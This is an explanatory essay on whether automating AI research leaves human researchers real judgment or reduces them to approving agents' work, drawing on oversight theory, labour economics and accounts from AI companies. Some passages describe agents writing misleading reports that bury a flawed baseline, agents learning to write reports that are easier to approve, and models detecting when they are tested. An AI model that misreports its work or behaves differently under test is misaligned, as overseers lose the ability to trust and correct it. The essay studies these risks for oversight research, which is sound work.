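# Whether automating AI research leaves human researchers with real judgment or residual tasks

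## Judgment, execution and checking in AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that produces new AI systems and improves existing ones. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. At the leading AI companies, coding agents (AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input) now write much of the code and run a growing share of the experiments, and the companies intend to give them more of the work. The human researchers who still work there may be deciding what to do and what to believe, or approving work that they did not do and cannot fully inspect.

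Whether human researchers keep real judgment matters because many plans for keeping AI development safe rely on a person's approval. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together AI scientists and policy experts. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Under the statement's first red line, an AI system may replicate or upgrade itself, or build new systems as capable as itself, only with "explicit human approval and assistance". Assistance implies that people take some part in the work, whereas approval implies only that someone agreed to it. The signatories did not specify what the person approving has to know, but another of their red lines, against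 systems that can consistently mislead their designers about such dangers, suggests that they meant informed approval.

OpenAI gave a comparable assurance in September 2026. By then it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the same document, the company promises to slow or stop development whenever it finds an unacceptable safety risk, a commitment that depends on someone finding such risks.

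Such assurances may not keep their meaning. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI R&D in July 2025. In the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded that human oversight of AI R&D would likely decline as AI systems took on more of the work. They wrote that people could in principle supervise those systems closely, but that researchers already struggle to understand fully what current systems produce, and further automation would probably bring fewer outputs that people can read and less time to read them. These conclusions are based on informed opinion rather than measurement.

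### How a frontier model gets built

Companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their day, by training very large neural networks on a great deal of data. A full-size training run costs too much for trial and error, so researchers first test their ideas in small experiments and use only a few of them in the large run. According to OpenAI, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations that measure whether the model got better, write the infrastructure to test the improvement at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

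Three researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have broken this work down much further. Economists who track automation usually start from a US database of about 1,000 occupations, but its nearest match to an AI researcher has tasks as vague as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. The list in Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) has more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases:

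- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, and where to allocate resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, the hardware beneath them, and the service that delivers models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployed systems and other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

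The phases form a loop because what a team learns in analysis informs its next decision. The tasks within each phase are fairly concrete. The "Run" phase, for instance, includes monitoring a training run, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run working properly again.

Epoch AI's researchers then rated each task by how far they thought current AI automates it. They call the ratings quite subjective and have asked for corrections. The scale is more useful here than the ratings.

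| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and stitches the pieces together |
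| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task end to end | Little or nothing |

At level 3 of Epoch AI's scale, the person still makes the decisions. At level 4 the person supervises, corrects course and approves, all of which can be done without understanding the work in any depth. Correcting course takes some understanding, but the problem may be as obvious as a crashed run or a missing chart. Level 4 includes both a researcher who reads the agent's code and repeats the key measurement and one who reads the summary and clicks "accept". Epoch AI built the scale to track how much of the work AI does, which doesn't require distinguishing between these two researchers, so a rating of 4 doesn't show what the human contributed.

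The ratings also apply to tasks, not jobs, so one person may work at level 4 in building and running and at level 1 in deciding. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August 2026. But a decision takes few words, so the volume of text is weak evidence of who decides.

### Conception, execution, checking and what is left over

Conception is deciding what to do, how to do it, and what will count as success. Execution is carrying out work whose aim and method somebody has already decided. Checking is inspecting work that someone or something else did, and approving or rejecting it. A residual task is one that people still do because nobody has automated it yet, not because it is part of a sensible job.

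Deciding and designing are mostly conception, and building and running are mostly execution. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that monitoring a large training run involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, so a person who is nominally executing also makes real decisions. Analysis is harder to classify. Toner and colleagues list interpreting unexpected results among a research scientist's tasks, next to forming hypotheses and setting priorities. A few lines later, when they divide an older list of research tasks between scientists and engineers, they assign the analysis of results to the research engineer, next to running experiments. Both placements are reasonable because analysis includes execution, such as plotting the scores from forty runs, and conception, such as working out whether a surprising score is a discovery or a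 bug. A team that delegates "analysis" to an agent delegates both unless someone separates them.

Epoch AI includes checking in its rating scale rather than listing it as a separate phase. On that scale, checking is what people do once a machine has done the rest, and it grows as the ratings rise. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that more automation could shift human involvement toward verifying that experiments have the right design and ran correctly.

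Residual tasks can be important. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks to progress. The problem is that researchers are left with these tasks but not the work that used to surround them. Choosing the next experiment may stay with people for some time, but a researcher who no longer builds, runs or analyzes anything has to base that choice on what the agents report.

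### Two things that "judgment" can mean

When company leaders say that people will keep the judgment, they often mean that people will set the goals. In a post that The Decoder reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that a key long-term role for people "will be deciding what is worth doing". Setting goals in this sense takes purposes, values and the authority to commit money and computers, but not much technical skill.

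Judgment can also mean the ability to tell whether a measured improvement is real, whether the experiment tested the question that prompted it, and how far the finding will hold at a larger scale. Research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and to know which results to trust, draws on both kinds of judgment.

One can have either without the other. A hospital board can decide to open a cancer ward although none of its members can read a scan, and the radiologist who reads the scans may have no say in the budget. Yet public statements tend to run the two together. In a second post from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that people "still set research priorities and judge results", as though whoever keeps the priorities will also keep the ability to judge. The academic literature has a similar bundle. After reviewing experiments on people working with AI, Margondai, Rader and colleagues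 (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, concluded that the human contribution must move toward specification, verification and oversight. Specification is largely a matter of goals. Verification calls for evaluative competence. (They add that this move is visible in experiments and, so far, barely visible in data on actual jobs.)

Setting goals is harder to separate from technical work in research than in bridge building, where politicians set the goals and leave the stress calculations to engineers. Most research goals come out of earlier results. For example, a team that learns that a new training method helps with mathematics and hurts elsewhere will then ask why. If the person who sets the priorities cannot tell a solid result from an artifact, the next priority will follow whatever the last report contained, and the agent's choices about what to report will begin to steer the program.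 Within a few rounds, that person can lose most of their influence over the goals while still formally setting them, even if nobody decided that this should happen. How fast it happens depends on how good the reports are, and with very reliable reports the loss might be small.

### A test of real judgment

Approval leaves a record and judgment mostly does not, so a test is useful. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, asked when a person who oversees an AI system is effective at reducing its risks. Their answer is that the person must meet four conditions, which are jointly sufficient and each necessary:

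- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role requires.

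Sterz and colleagues wrote with the European Union's AI Act in mind, and their examples are factory robots, hiring tools and university admissions. But nothing limits their conditions to those settings. In research, the risk to reduce is that a wrong or dangerous conclusion is used in building the next model. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not require perfect knowledge. They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On that view, a person who signs off a result with no means of understanding it is not morally responsible for it, even if the company's records list them as responsible.

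A simple example shows what the conditions demand. A training recipe specifies the data a model learns from, the order of that data, and the training settings. A company uses recipe A and wants to know whether recipe B is better. An AI agent designs the comparison, trains several small models with each recipe, scores them on a set of test questions, and writes a report. Recipe B scores 1.5 points higher, and the agent recommends it for the next large run. A researcher must accept or reject that conclusion.

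Suppose the agent tuned the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network) for recipe B but left recipe A on an old default, and this difference caused the whole gap. The conclusion is then wrong, even though every sentence in the report is true and both learning rates appear in a table near the end. The same report could also result if the gap were no larger than the variation between two runs of a single recipe, or if some of the test questions had slipped into recipe B's training data.

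The "reject" button in the company's process is little evidence that the researcher has causal power over this conclusion. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence a system. The button is a pseudo-option if the large run starts tonight with recipe B unless someone objects, but nobody handles objections until Monday. It is also one if a rejection merely prompts the agent to rewrite the report until somebody approves it.

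Epistemic access is the condition most at risk. The researcher needs the code, the settings and the raw scores, and enough expertise to see that an old default learning rate puts recipe A at a disadvantage. Chan and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of oversight, under which a person must both understand the R&D process and exercise informed control over it. They note that automation could help, because agents leave far more extensive logs of their work than a human colleague would, and AI tools can search those logs. But the logs help only if the researcher knows what to look for or has a tool that can find it.

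The other two conditions depend partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Reading the fortieth clean report of the week may have a similar effect. As for intentions, a researcher who invented recipe B, or whose team will miss its deadline if the large run is delayed, has reasons to approve it that are unrelated to the evidence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which connects these four conditions to research on work design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

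Time is another practical requirement. Sterz and colleagues say time pressure can undermine knowledge and, in extreme cases, the power to act. It deserves more prominence in AI research, because agents can produce conclusions much faster than people can examine them. Suppose each report contains a comparison that takes four hours to check properly. A researcher with twenty hours a week for checking can then check five reports. If the agents deliver fifty a week, the other forty-five must wait or be skimmed, and a company racing its competitors probably won't let them wait. Automation could also free up hours for checking, as Chan and colleagues observe, but they add that researchers might spend those hours making models more capable instead.

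### Three researchers and one report

Any of three quite different people could receive the flawed report on recipe B, and each would have the same formal authority to reject it.

A researcher who did part of the work might notice that the report's scores for recipe A are too low. If she trained models with that recipe last month, she would remember that they usually score about a point and a half higher. She would then check the settings and find the old default. She would not need to be cleverer than the agent, only to remember a result she had produced herself. But her involvement could also bias her. If she is attached to recipe A, she may look for faults in any report that favors its rival and accept too easily one that does not.

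A researcher who only chose the question can still catch a result that answers the wrong one, a serious error that a more technical reader might miss. He asked for the comparison because the company wants models that can stick with long programming jobs, so he sees at once that the agent used short test questions. Had the agent used the right test, he would have accepted the conclusion despite the problem with the learning rate. He has judgment in the goal-setting sense but not much in the evaluative sense.

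The researcher who only approves the report can check whether its charts agree with its text and whether any section is missing. Beyond that, he has to rely on the agent's track record, which can be reasonable. If 98 of every 100 such reports are right, he will be right 98 times by accepting them all. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. But a person who would accept the report whether it was right or wrong adds nothing to it, and two in every hundred accepted conclusions are still false. If he could reject one of the two bad reports without rejecting any good ones, the rate of false conclusions among those accepted would fall to about one in a hundred, and that drop would measure his judgment.

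These three positions describe what a person did on one experiment, not everything they know. An approver who spent ten years training models may spot the weak baseline faster than a newcomer who helped run it. An approver with time can also gain some of the access they lack by having recipe A rerun with a better learning rate or having a second agent look for flaws in the report, and a company could audit how well its approvers understand what they sign. Each of these measures partly involves the approver in the research again.

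## The view that automation moves researchers up to setting direction

On one view, agents will take over the coding and experiments, and researchers will spend their time deciding which work is worth doing. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out a detailed version of this view in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. They compare the progress of Anthropic's Claude models to an employee's career. A new employee gets a fully specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark say that in engineering, people still give Claude the goal but no longer need to give it the method.

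At first, engineers wrote the code themselves, and chatbots supplied short snippets. Now Claude writes most of it, and engineers direct and review. Favaro and Clark expect people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs. Agents have begun to review code too, and an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. Similarly, in research, once agents can run experiments, people decide which ones are worth running. In one project from April 2026, people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment.

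Favaro and Clark say that the human role is "narrowing at each step", but that it now extends to many more projects, so that "each engineer or researcher is steering far more work than before". Economists have reasons to expect this narrower role to be more valuable.

### Why cheap execution can make other work more valuable

The standard model comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which Autor, Levy and Murnane asked why firms that bought computers also hired more college graduates. They divided jobs into routine and nonroutine tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as doing a bookkeeper's calculations or watching the temperature on a steel finishing line. It is nonroutine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to write it down, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or managing other people.

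They then made three assumptions. Computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones. Neither kind of task can fully stand in for the other. And the more routine work gets done, the more an extra hour of nonroutine work produces: a lawyer with a comprehensive search of the literature, for instance, does better legal research. In their formula, output is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

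where R is routine work by people, C is the work of computers, N is nonroutine work by people, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. Computers simply add to routine labor. When they get cheaper, firms use more of them, and the value of an extra hour of nonroutine work rises in proportion to ((R + C)/N)^(1−β). With β at 0.2, ten times as much routine work for the same amount of nonroutine work makes that hour about 6.3 times as valuable.

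US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model fairly well. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analytic and interactive work, especially in industries that were computerizing quickly. Autor and colleagues estimated that these task shifts could explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations that had kept the same name.

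The boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks has held up less well. In 2003, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check counted as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. Machine learning removed the need to write them down, and a coding agent that works out its own method from a vague request is doing nonroutine work by the 2003 definition. The complementarity still holds, so whatever machines cannot yet do gains value when the work around it gets cheaper. But nothing in the model implies that humans will always be the ones setting research directions.

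### Cheap prediction and two kinds of judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) distinguish prediction from judgment and treat AI as a technology for prediction. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgment as working out what each possible outcome would be worth. For example, when a bank sees a suspicious card payment, a machine can estimate the chance of fraud. To decide what to do, the bank must also know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through, and somebody has to spend time working that out.

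Prediction makes the time spent on judgment go further, because a decision-maker can think only about the situation they face. Without it, they may have to think through situations that never arise. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016) makes this argument in plain terms with a medical example, in which cheaper diagnosis leads doctors to diagnose more often, so more patients need to talk through the risks and side effects of a treatment. In the formal result, the benefit disappears if judgment takes too long, because the decision-maker falls back on a safe default and doesn't use the prediction. The benefit is also smaller if judgment is very quick, because they could have thought through several situations anyway.

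This definition of judgment is also narrower than the everyday meaning. In the case of the flawed report on recipe B, whether the recipe's gain is real is a question about the state of the world, so it counts as prediction, which becomes easier to obtain. Only how much a false gain would cost the company counts as judgment. The 2019 argument therefore supports a rising value for setting goals and weighing stakes, but has little bearing on the ability to tell a good result from a bad one. It also rests on the assumption that only people can exercise judgment.

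The same economists later split judgment in two. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a worker improves a product step by step. At each step the worker spots a further improvement with probability γ, which they call opportunity judgment, and gains a net benefit M by making it. The process ends when the worker fails to spot one, so its expected value is

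V = γM / (1 − γ)

A worker who spots the next improvement half the time can expect a total of M, and one who spots it nine times in ten can expect 9M. A tool that raises M by one unit therefore adds one unit to the first worker's expected total and nine to the second's. Tools always complement opportunity judgment, the ability to spot the next improvement, and choosing the next experiment looks very much like that ability.

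Payoff judgment is knowing what to do once the situation is clear, as when a physician has a diagnosis and must find a treatment. Agrawal and colleagues find a weaker result for this kind of judgment, which gains value only if people's effort does not fall too far. People put in less effort when they have a good tool because each extra bit of effort gains them less. Deciding whether to build the next model on a reported finding is more like payoff judgment than the other kind.

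Evidence from hiring gives the general argument some support. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found in *The Remainder Effect* that employers asked for more detailed skills in job advertisements after automation events.

### Amdahl's law and the researcher with five projects

Suppose a research project takes one person 50 hours, 40 on execution and 10 on direction. Working 50 hours a week, the researcher finishes one project a week. Agents then cut the researcher's execution time to almost zero. Each project now needs only the 10 hours of direction, so the same person can direct five projects a week.

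She cannot direct more than five at that pace, however fast the agents become. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for programs that run on many processors at once. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster and the rest does not, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If p is 0.8, making execution ten times faster makes the whole project about 3.6 times faster. Making execution a hundred times faster makes the project 4.8 times faster, and the project's speedup can never exceed 5. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the slow part is the decisions for which an agent cannot predict what the person wants. Anthropic reports an early sign of this, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as agents produced more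 code.

Judgment becomes scarce because of this limit. Once execution is a hundred times faster, making it ten times faster again raises the researcher's output by less than 4%, so the company gains much more from better direction than from better execution. Each good choice also matters more, because a researcher who is good at spotting promising ideas can now improve five projects a week instead of one.

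### How much thought each decision gets

A scarce resource can be valuable and still be spread very thin. In the example, the company can use the freed hours in several ways:

| | Projects per week | Hours of direction per project | Total human hours per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Execution free, no extra projects | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Execution free, five projects | 5 | 10 | 10 |
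| Execution free, ten projects | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With five projects, the researcher still has ten hours to direct each one, but she spends only a fifth as long on it as she used to. She has lost nothing if she did all her thinking in the ten hours labeled "direction". But if she did some of it while writing the code and watching the runs, then part of her judgment was in the forty hours that the company counted as execution. The researcher who recognized recipe A's usual score had learned it during such hours.

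She also has new work, instructing agents and checking their output. In Liang's model, this work grows in proportion to the size of the task. If it takes five hours a project, she can direct only 3.3 projects a week, and if her manager still expects five, she has ten hours for each project's fifteen hours of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand.

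The row of the table with no extra projects is the hopeful one. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who has a fixed amount of time and makes a product whose value depends on multiplying the quality of every task, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest, which can improve their quality. A researcher would then spend fifty hours thinking instead of ten.

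Whether that happens depends on how the employer uses the time saved, and the incentives mostly favor more projects. Before automation, halving the hours the researcher spends directing each project would have raised her output by about 11%. Once execution takes none of her time, the same cut doubles her output. Her hours of direction have therefore become the most valuable, but a company in a hurry also gains the most by cutting them. The 2003 task model contains the same tension, since an hour of nonroutine work gains value there because there is less of it for each unit of routine work. Chan and colleagues add that companies might respond to automation by employing fewer researchers, which would leave fewer people to oversee the work.

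Anthropic's own account suggests that researchers will take on more projects. Its employees cover "a broader surface" than before and have far more ideas than the company can pursue. One recalled days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Favaro and Clark also describe a possible future in which people still set directions and judge results while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If that extra work consisted of projects like the one above, each would get between 3 and 30 minutes of human time. Directing a project in 3 minutes probably means reading a summary and agreeing with it. The journalist Kelsey Piper expects something similar in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), where the human role shrinks to reading results and reviewing reports.

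### Whether better tools can stretch attention

Defenders of the promotion view can reply that the hours people spend on research are a poor measure of how much they direct it. The head of a large laboratory directs experiments well by knowing when to step in, without repeating them all. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which presents a system for running research projects with AI, similarly argues that human expertise is most useful at a few high-leverage decision points. One mode of the system pauses for a person at three of these points, including the design of the experiment, and another pauses at six. The paper also argues that requiring a person to approve every step loses the efficiency that automation was supposed to bring.

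Machines can also do some of the checking. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. That would be a real help to a person with ten hours per project, though the reviewer would still have missed most of the bugs.

Liang's simulations show how far such help might go. In one setup, 30% of the decisions in a task are novel and the agent catches none of its own mistakes. Human effort is 0.84 units per decision, and only about a third of it goes into specifying what the person wants. In another, the agent is more accurate and catches 80% of its mistakes, and Liang also assumes that checking each decision takes less than half as much effort. Total effort falls to 0.36 units, more than four fifths of which is specification. People in this second setup mostly set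 direction, and checking and correcting nearly disappear. But this result depends on assuming that agents catch most of their own errors and that people can safely check less. Liang notes that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience, which grows with the amount of work.

*AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* (Schaffner and Torgler, 2026) agrees that output is becoming abundant while accountable judgment stays scarce, but points out that AI can also generate plausible critiques and rationales. When a director asks an agent to summarize why it rejected an alternative, the agent may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the choice. The paper recommends keeping records during the work, including rejected alternatives and the occasions when a person overruled the machine, which would help if someone has time to read them.

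The decision points also won't necessarily fall where people are most useful. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps and let AI carry out several neighboring steps in a chain. They show that people then don't always keep the steps they are comparatively best at, contrary to the usual logic. For example, a researcher might be better than an agent at choosing a fair baseline, but if the agent handles everything before and after that choice, stopping the chain to ask her may take more time and effort than her better answer seems to be worth.

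The view that researchers will move up to setting direction can also be a recommendation rather than a forecast. Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argues that accountable people should decide which questions matter and what findings mean even if AI outperforms them. Mohseni adds the condition that the scientific community must keep the ability and skills to explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, which company statements tend to leave out.

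That condition is easiest to meet where a machine can check the answer, as with code that has good tests or mathematics with formal proofs. One person could direct a great deal of such work well. Liang places frontier research in the hardest category, where many decisions are new and no automatic check can settle whether the result is right. Tools save the least human effort on this research, which is also the work where the companies most want to keep people in charge.

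## The view that automation reduces researchers to checking

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the Marxist writer Harry Braverman argued that employers tend to take decisions away from skilled workers. The book gave rise to labor process theory, the study of how employers divide, direct and control work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a separate argument about the operators of automated plants, based on how engineers design machines rather than on employers' desire for control. Either argument could explain how researchers end up approving work they cannot judge. Bainbridge's fits AI research better, though it has to be supplemented with some of Braverman's.

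### How an employer takes over a craft

Braverman argues that employers have to take control of the work itself because they pay for a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. He borrows the story of an officer in Munich who had caterpillars make lace. The officer spread a paste of leaves on a stone, drew a pattern on it in olive oil, and let the caterpillars eat and spin their way up, avoiding the oil. Caterpillars can do little else, so the officer knew what he was getting. A person can do almost anything, which makes human labor more useful but less predictable. Workers also won't own the product, so they have little reason to do as much in the time they are paid for as the employer would like.

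Controlling work requires knowing how it is done. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", learned this as a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company. His men held back their output because they expected that producing more would mean working harder for the same pay, and Taylor admitted that he would have done the same in their place. He could order them to go faster, but he thought that together they knew ten times as much about the work as he did. A foreman who knows so much less than his men cannot tell whether a job is slow because it is difficult or because the worker is holding back.

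Taylor responded by collecting the knowledge. Cutting metal on a lathe involved twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut, and machinists had set them by experience. Taylor recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over twenty-six years and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. Machinists then had to follow instructions based on his data.

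Once management held the knowledge, it could take over the planning too. Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". A planning department would write out each worker's task at least a day ahead, including the method and the time allowed. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, and he expected it to spread to offices, where managers would divide mental work in the same way.

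The remaining step makes labor cheaper. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, observed in 1832 that an employer who divides a job into parts can buy exactly the skill each part needs. Braverman describes an American meatpacking plant with more than thirty specialties and wages from 16 to 50 cents an hour. If a ten-hour job contains one hour of 50-cent work and nine hours of 18-cent work, hiring one worker who can do all of it costs $5.00, while dividing it between two workers costs $2.12.

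Defenders of this arrangement say that it saves scarce experts for the work that only they can do, which is similar to the promotion view of researchers. Braverman grants that this can be true temporarily, as in wartime, but he thinks it is mostly an excuse, because employers who divide work this way destroy all-round skill and then teach people only what their own task requires. But he expects a few people to keep special knowledge and escape the simple work, so his theory leaves open whether AI researchers resemble the machinists or the planning department.

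### Kraft's programmers and their managers

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied this kind of argument to software in *Pushing Professionalism* (1974). He observed that most managers, even those who had once been programmers, could not tell a well-written program from a bad one and usually had to "take what the programmer offers". Programmers were employees who controlled both how they worked and what they delivered. According to Kraft, managers found this intolerable and responded by breaking programming into several lesser occupations, ranking them, and presenting the ranks as a career.

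Kraft went further in *Programmers and Managers* (1977), arguing that managers were using new programming methods to replace expensive skilled people with cheaper, less skilled ones. His main example was structured programming, which restricts programmers to a few standard ways of ordering the steps of a program. *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that he saw the same purpose in ready-made program modules, in teams organized under a chief programmer, and even in the locked computer room, which kept the people who wrote programs away from the machines that ran them. He conceded that the inventors of these methods had not intended this.

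In *A book review*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1978) replied that Kraft had given almost no evidence. He wrote that competent programmers were so scarce that a manager would be very foolish to replace experienced ones with cheap beginners. He argued that machines had taken over the clerical tedium but left the non-routine part of programming. Customers had also become more ambitious, he added, so the profession needed more intellectual sophistication. Dijkstra was hardly neutral, since his own work had helped to establish structured programming, but he was right that programming was becoming more demanding. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, written about three decades later, most of Kraft's forecasts had failed and software had become too complex for the deskilling he predicted.

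Kraft's account of the motive has held up somewhat better. The historians Ensmenger and Aspray argue that structured programming and similar innovations reflected companies' concerns about the supply, training and management of programmers. Companies wanted programming to be easier to manage but largely failed to make it so. Kraft himself had named an obstacle in 1974, when he observed that programming has few firm rules against which a manager could check performance. Nobody managed to reduce programming to slide-rule calculations, as Taylor had done for work on the lathe.

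Coding agents avoid this obstacle because nobody has to write the rules down. In Braverman's factory, management does the planning and checking, and workers carry out instructions they don't understand. In an AI company, agents carry out the work and the researcher checks it, which unexpectedly puts the researcher in management, at least nominally. The researcher resembles Kraft's managers in particular, some of whom had once written programs but could no longer judge the ones they received.

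### Automating what one can and leaving the rest

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains how automation can reduce a job to leftover tasks without anybody intending it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and operators get the rest. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary mix, because the designers chose only what to automate. Some may be trivial and others very hard, and nobody has asked whether a person who does only these tasks can do them well. They usually include monitoring, because somebody has to notice when the automatic system fails, but people are bad at watching a system that rarely fails.

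This can happen even if no manager wants control. A researcher who works alone, with an agent she chose and pays for, will also be left to watch the agent and do whatever it cannot.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) build on another of Bainbridge's ironies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that as an automated system becomes more capable, its operators lose skill and awareness, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

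One account describes a person who uses an agent for her own purposes and is also supposed to supervise it. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue. To answer properly, she needs to know at every request what it plans to do, what it has already done and what might go wrong next. Someone who had done the work would remember most of this, but she has to reconstruct it from long logs while waiting for her own task to finish. After enough requests, she stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

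Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent can learn from the reviewer's approvals, a problem Bainbridge's operators did not face. In the recipe B example, the agent had tuned one recipe and left the other on an old default. Its report might open with the mismatch in learning rates or leave it in a table near the end, and a tired reviewer will approve the second version more often. Suppose the company treats approval as a sign of success and trains the next agent on it. Even though nobody asked for misleading reports, that agent will write more like the second version, which are easier to approve and harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not shown it operating inside an AI company.

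One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorize the action. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the systems change again. The first answer is better, because the second depends on how long the effects on people last, and much of the evidence they cite for this is users' own accounts and an early brain-recording study of people writing essays. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person must also read the explanation, which may be wrong.

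### Warnings from people who build AI

Mitchell and colleagues discuss users of agents in general, but some AI researchers have described something similar in their own work. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), by the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, mainly warns that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less and less informative. Selsam also wrote that people are losing both "the ability and the will" to make research their own when models drive it. He said that researchers and engineers depend on models even to perceive what is going on, and that he barely looked at raw code himself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, as saying that there is no choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first one produced. He thought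 that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

These are two people's impressions, and researchers who still read everything have less reason to post about it. Selsam's mention of "the will" adds the question of motivation to Bainbridge's argument, which concerns what operators are able to do. Braverman wrote that workers who sell their labor also "surrender their interest in the labor process", because it has become somebody else's responsibility. A researcher might likewise stop caring how a result came about once an agent is responsible for producing it, even if he could still find out.

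The most detailed warning comes from *Atria Dawn* (2026), in which the developers of a large language model for research and engineering, also called Atria Dawn, study how they built it. The paper, whose corresponding authors are at Fudan University in Shanghai, draws on 769 task records from 56 participants. Participants reported that people made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. Over four weeks, however, the agents went from taking a median of 11.0 actions for each prompt a person gave them to taking 28.5. The developers conclude that researchers kept authority, but that each decision came to depend on more agent work than one person can closely inspect. They fear that people may become "reviewers who can only say 'yes'".

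On this view, people can only ask for what they know enough to ask for. As agents go beyond that knowledge, a reviewer will have no better alternative in mind and no way to assess the result, even if the reviewer is well rested and has a whole week to spare.

### Which premises survive in AI research

Braverman's first premise, that companies employ researchers for their time and cannot specify in advance what a month of it will yield, still holds. Similarly, a company that gives an agent a vague request is now buying work of uncertain quality, and someone has to assess it.

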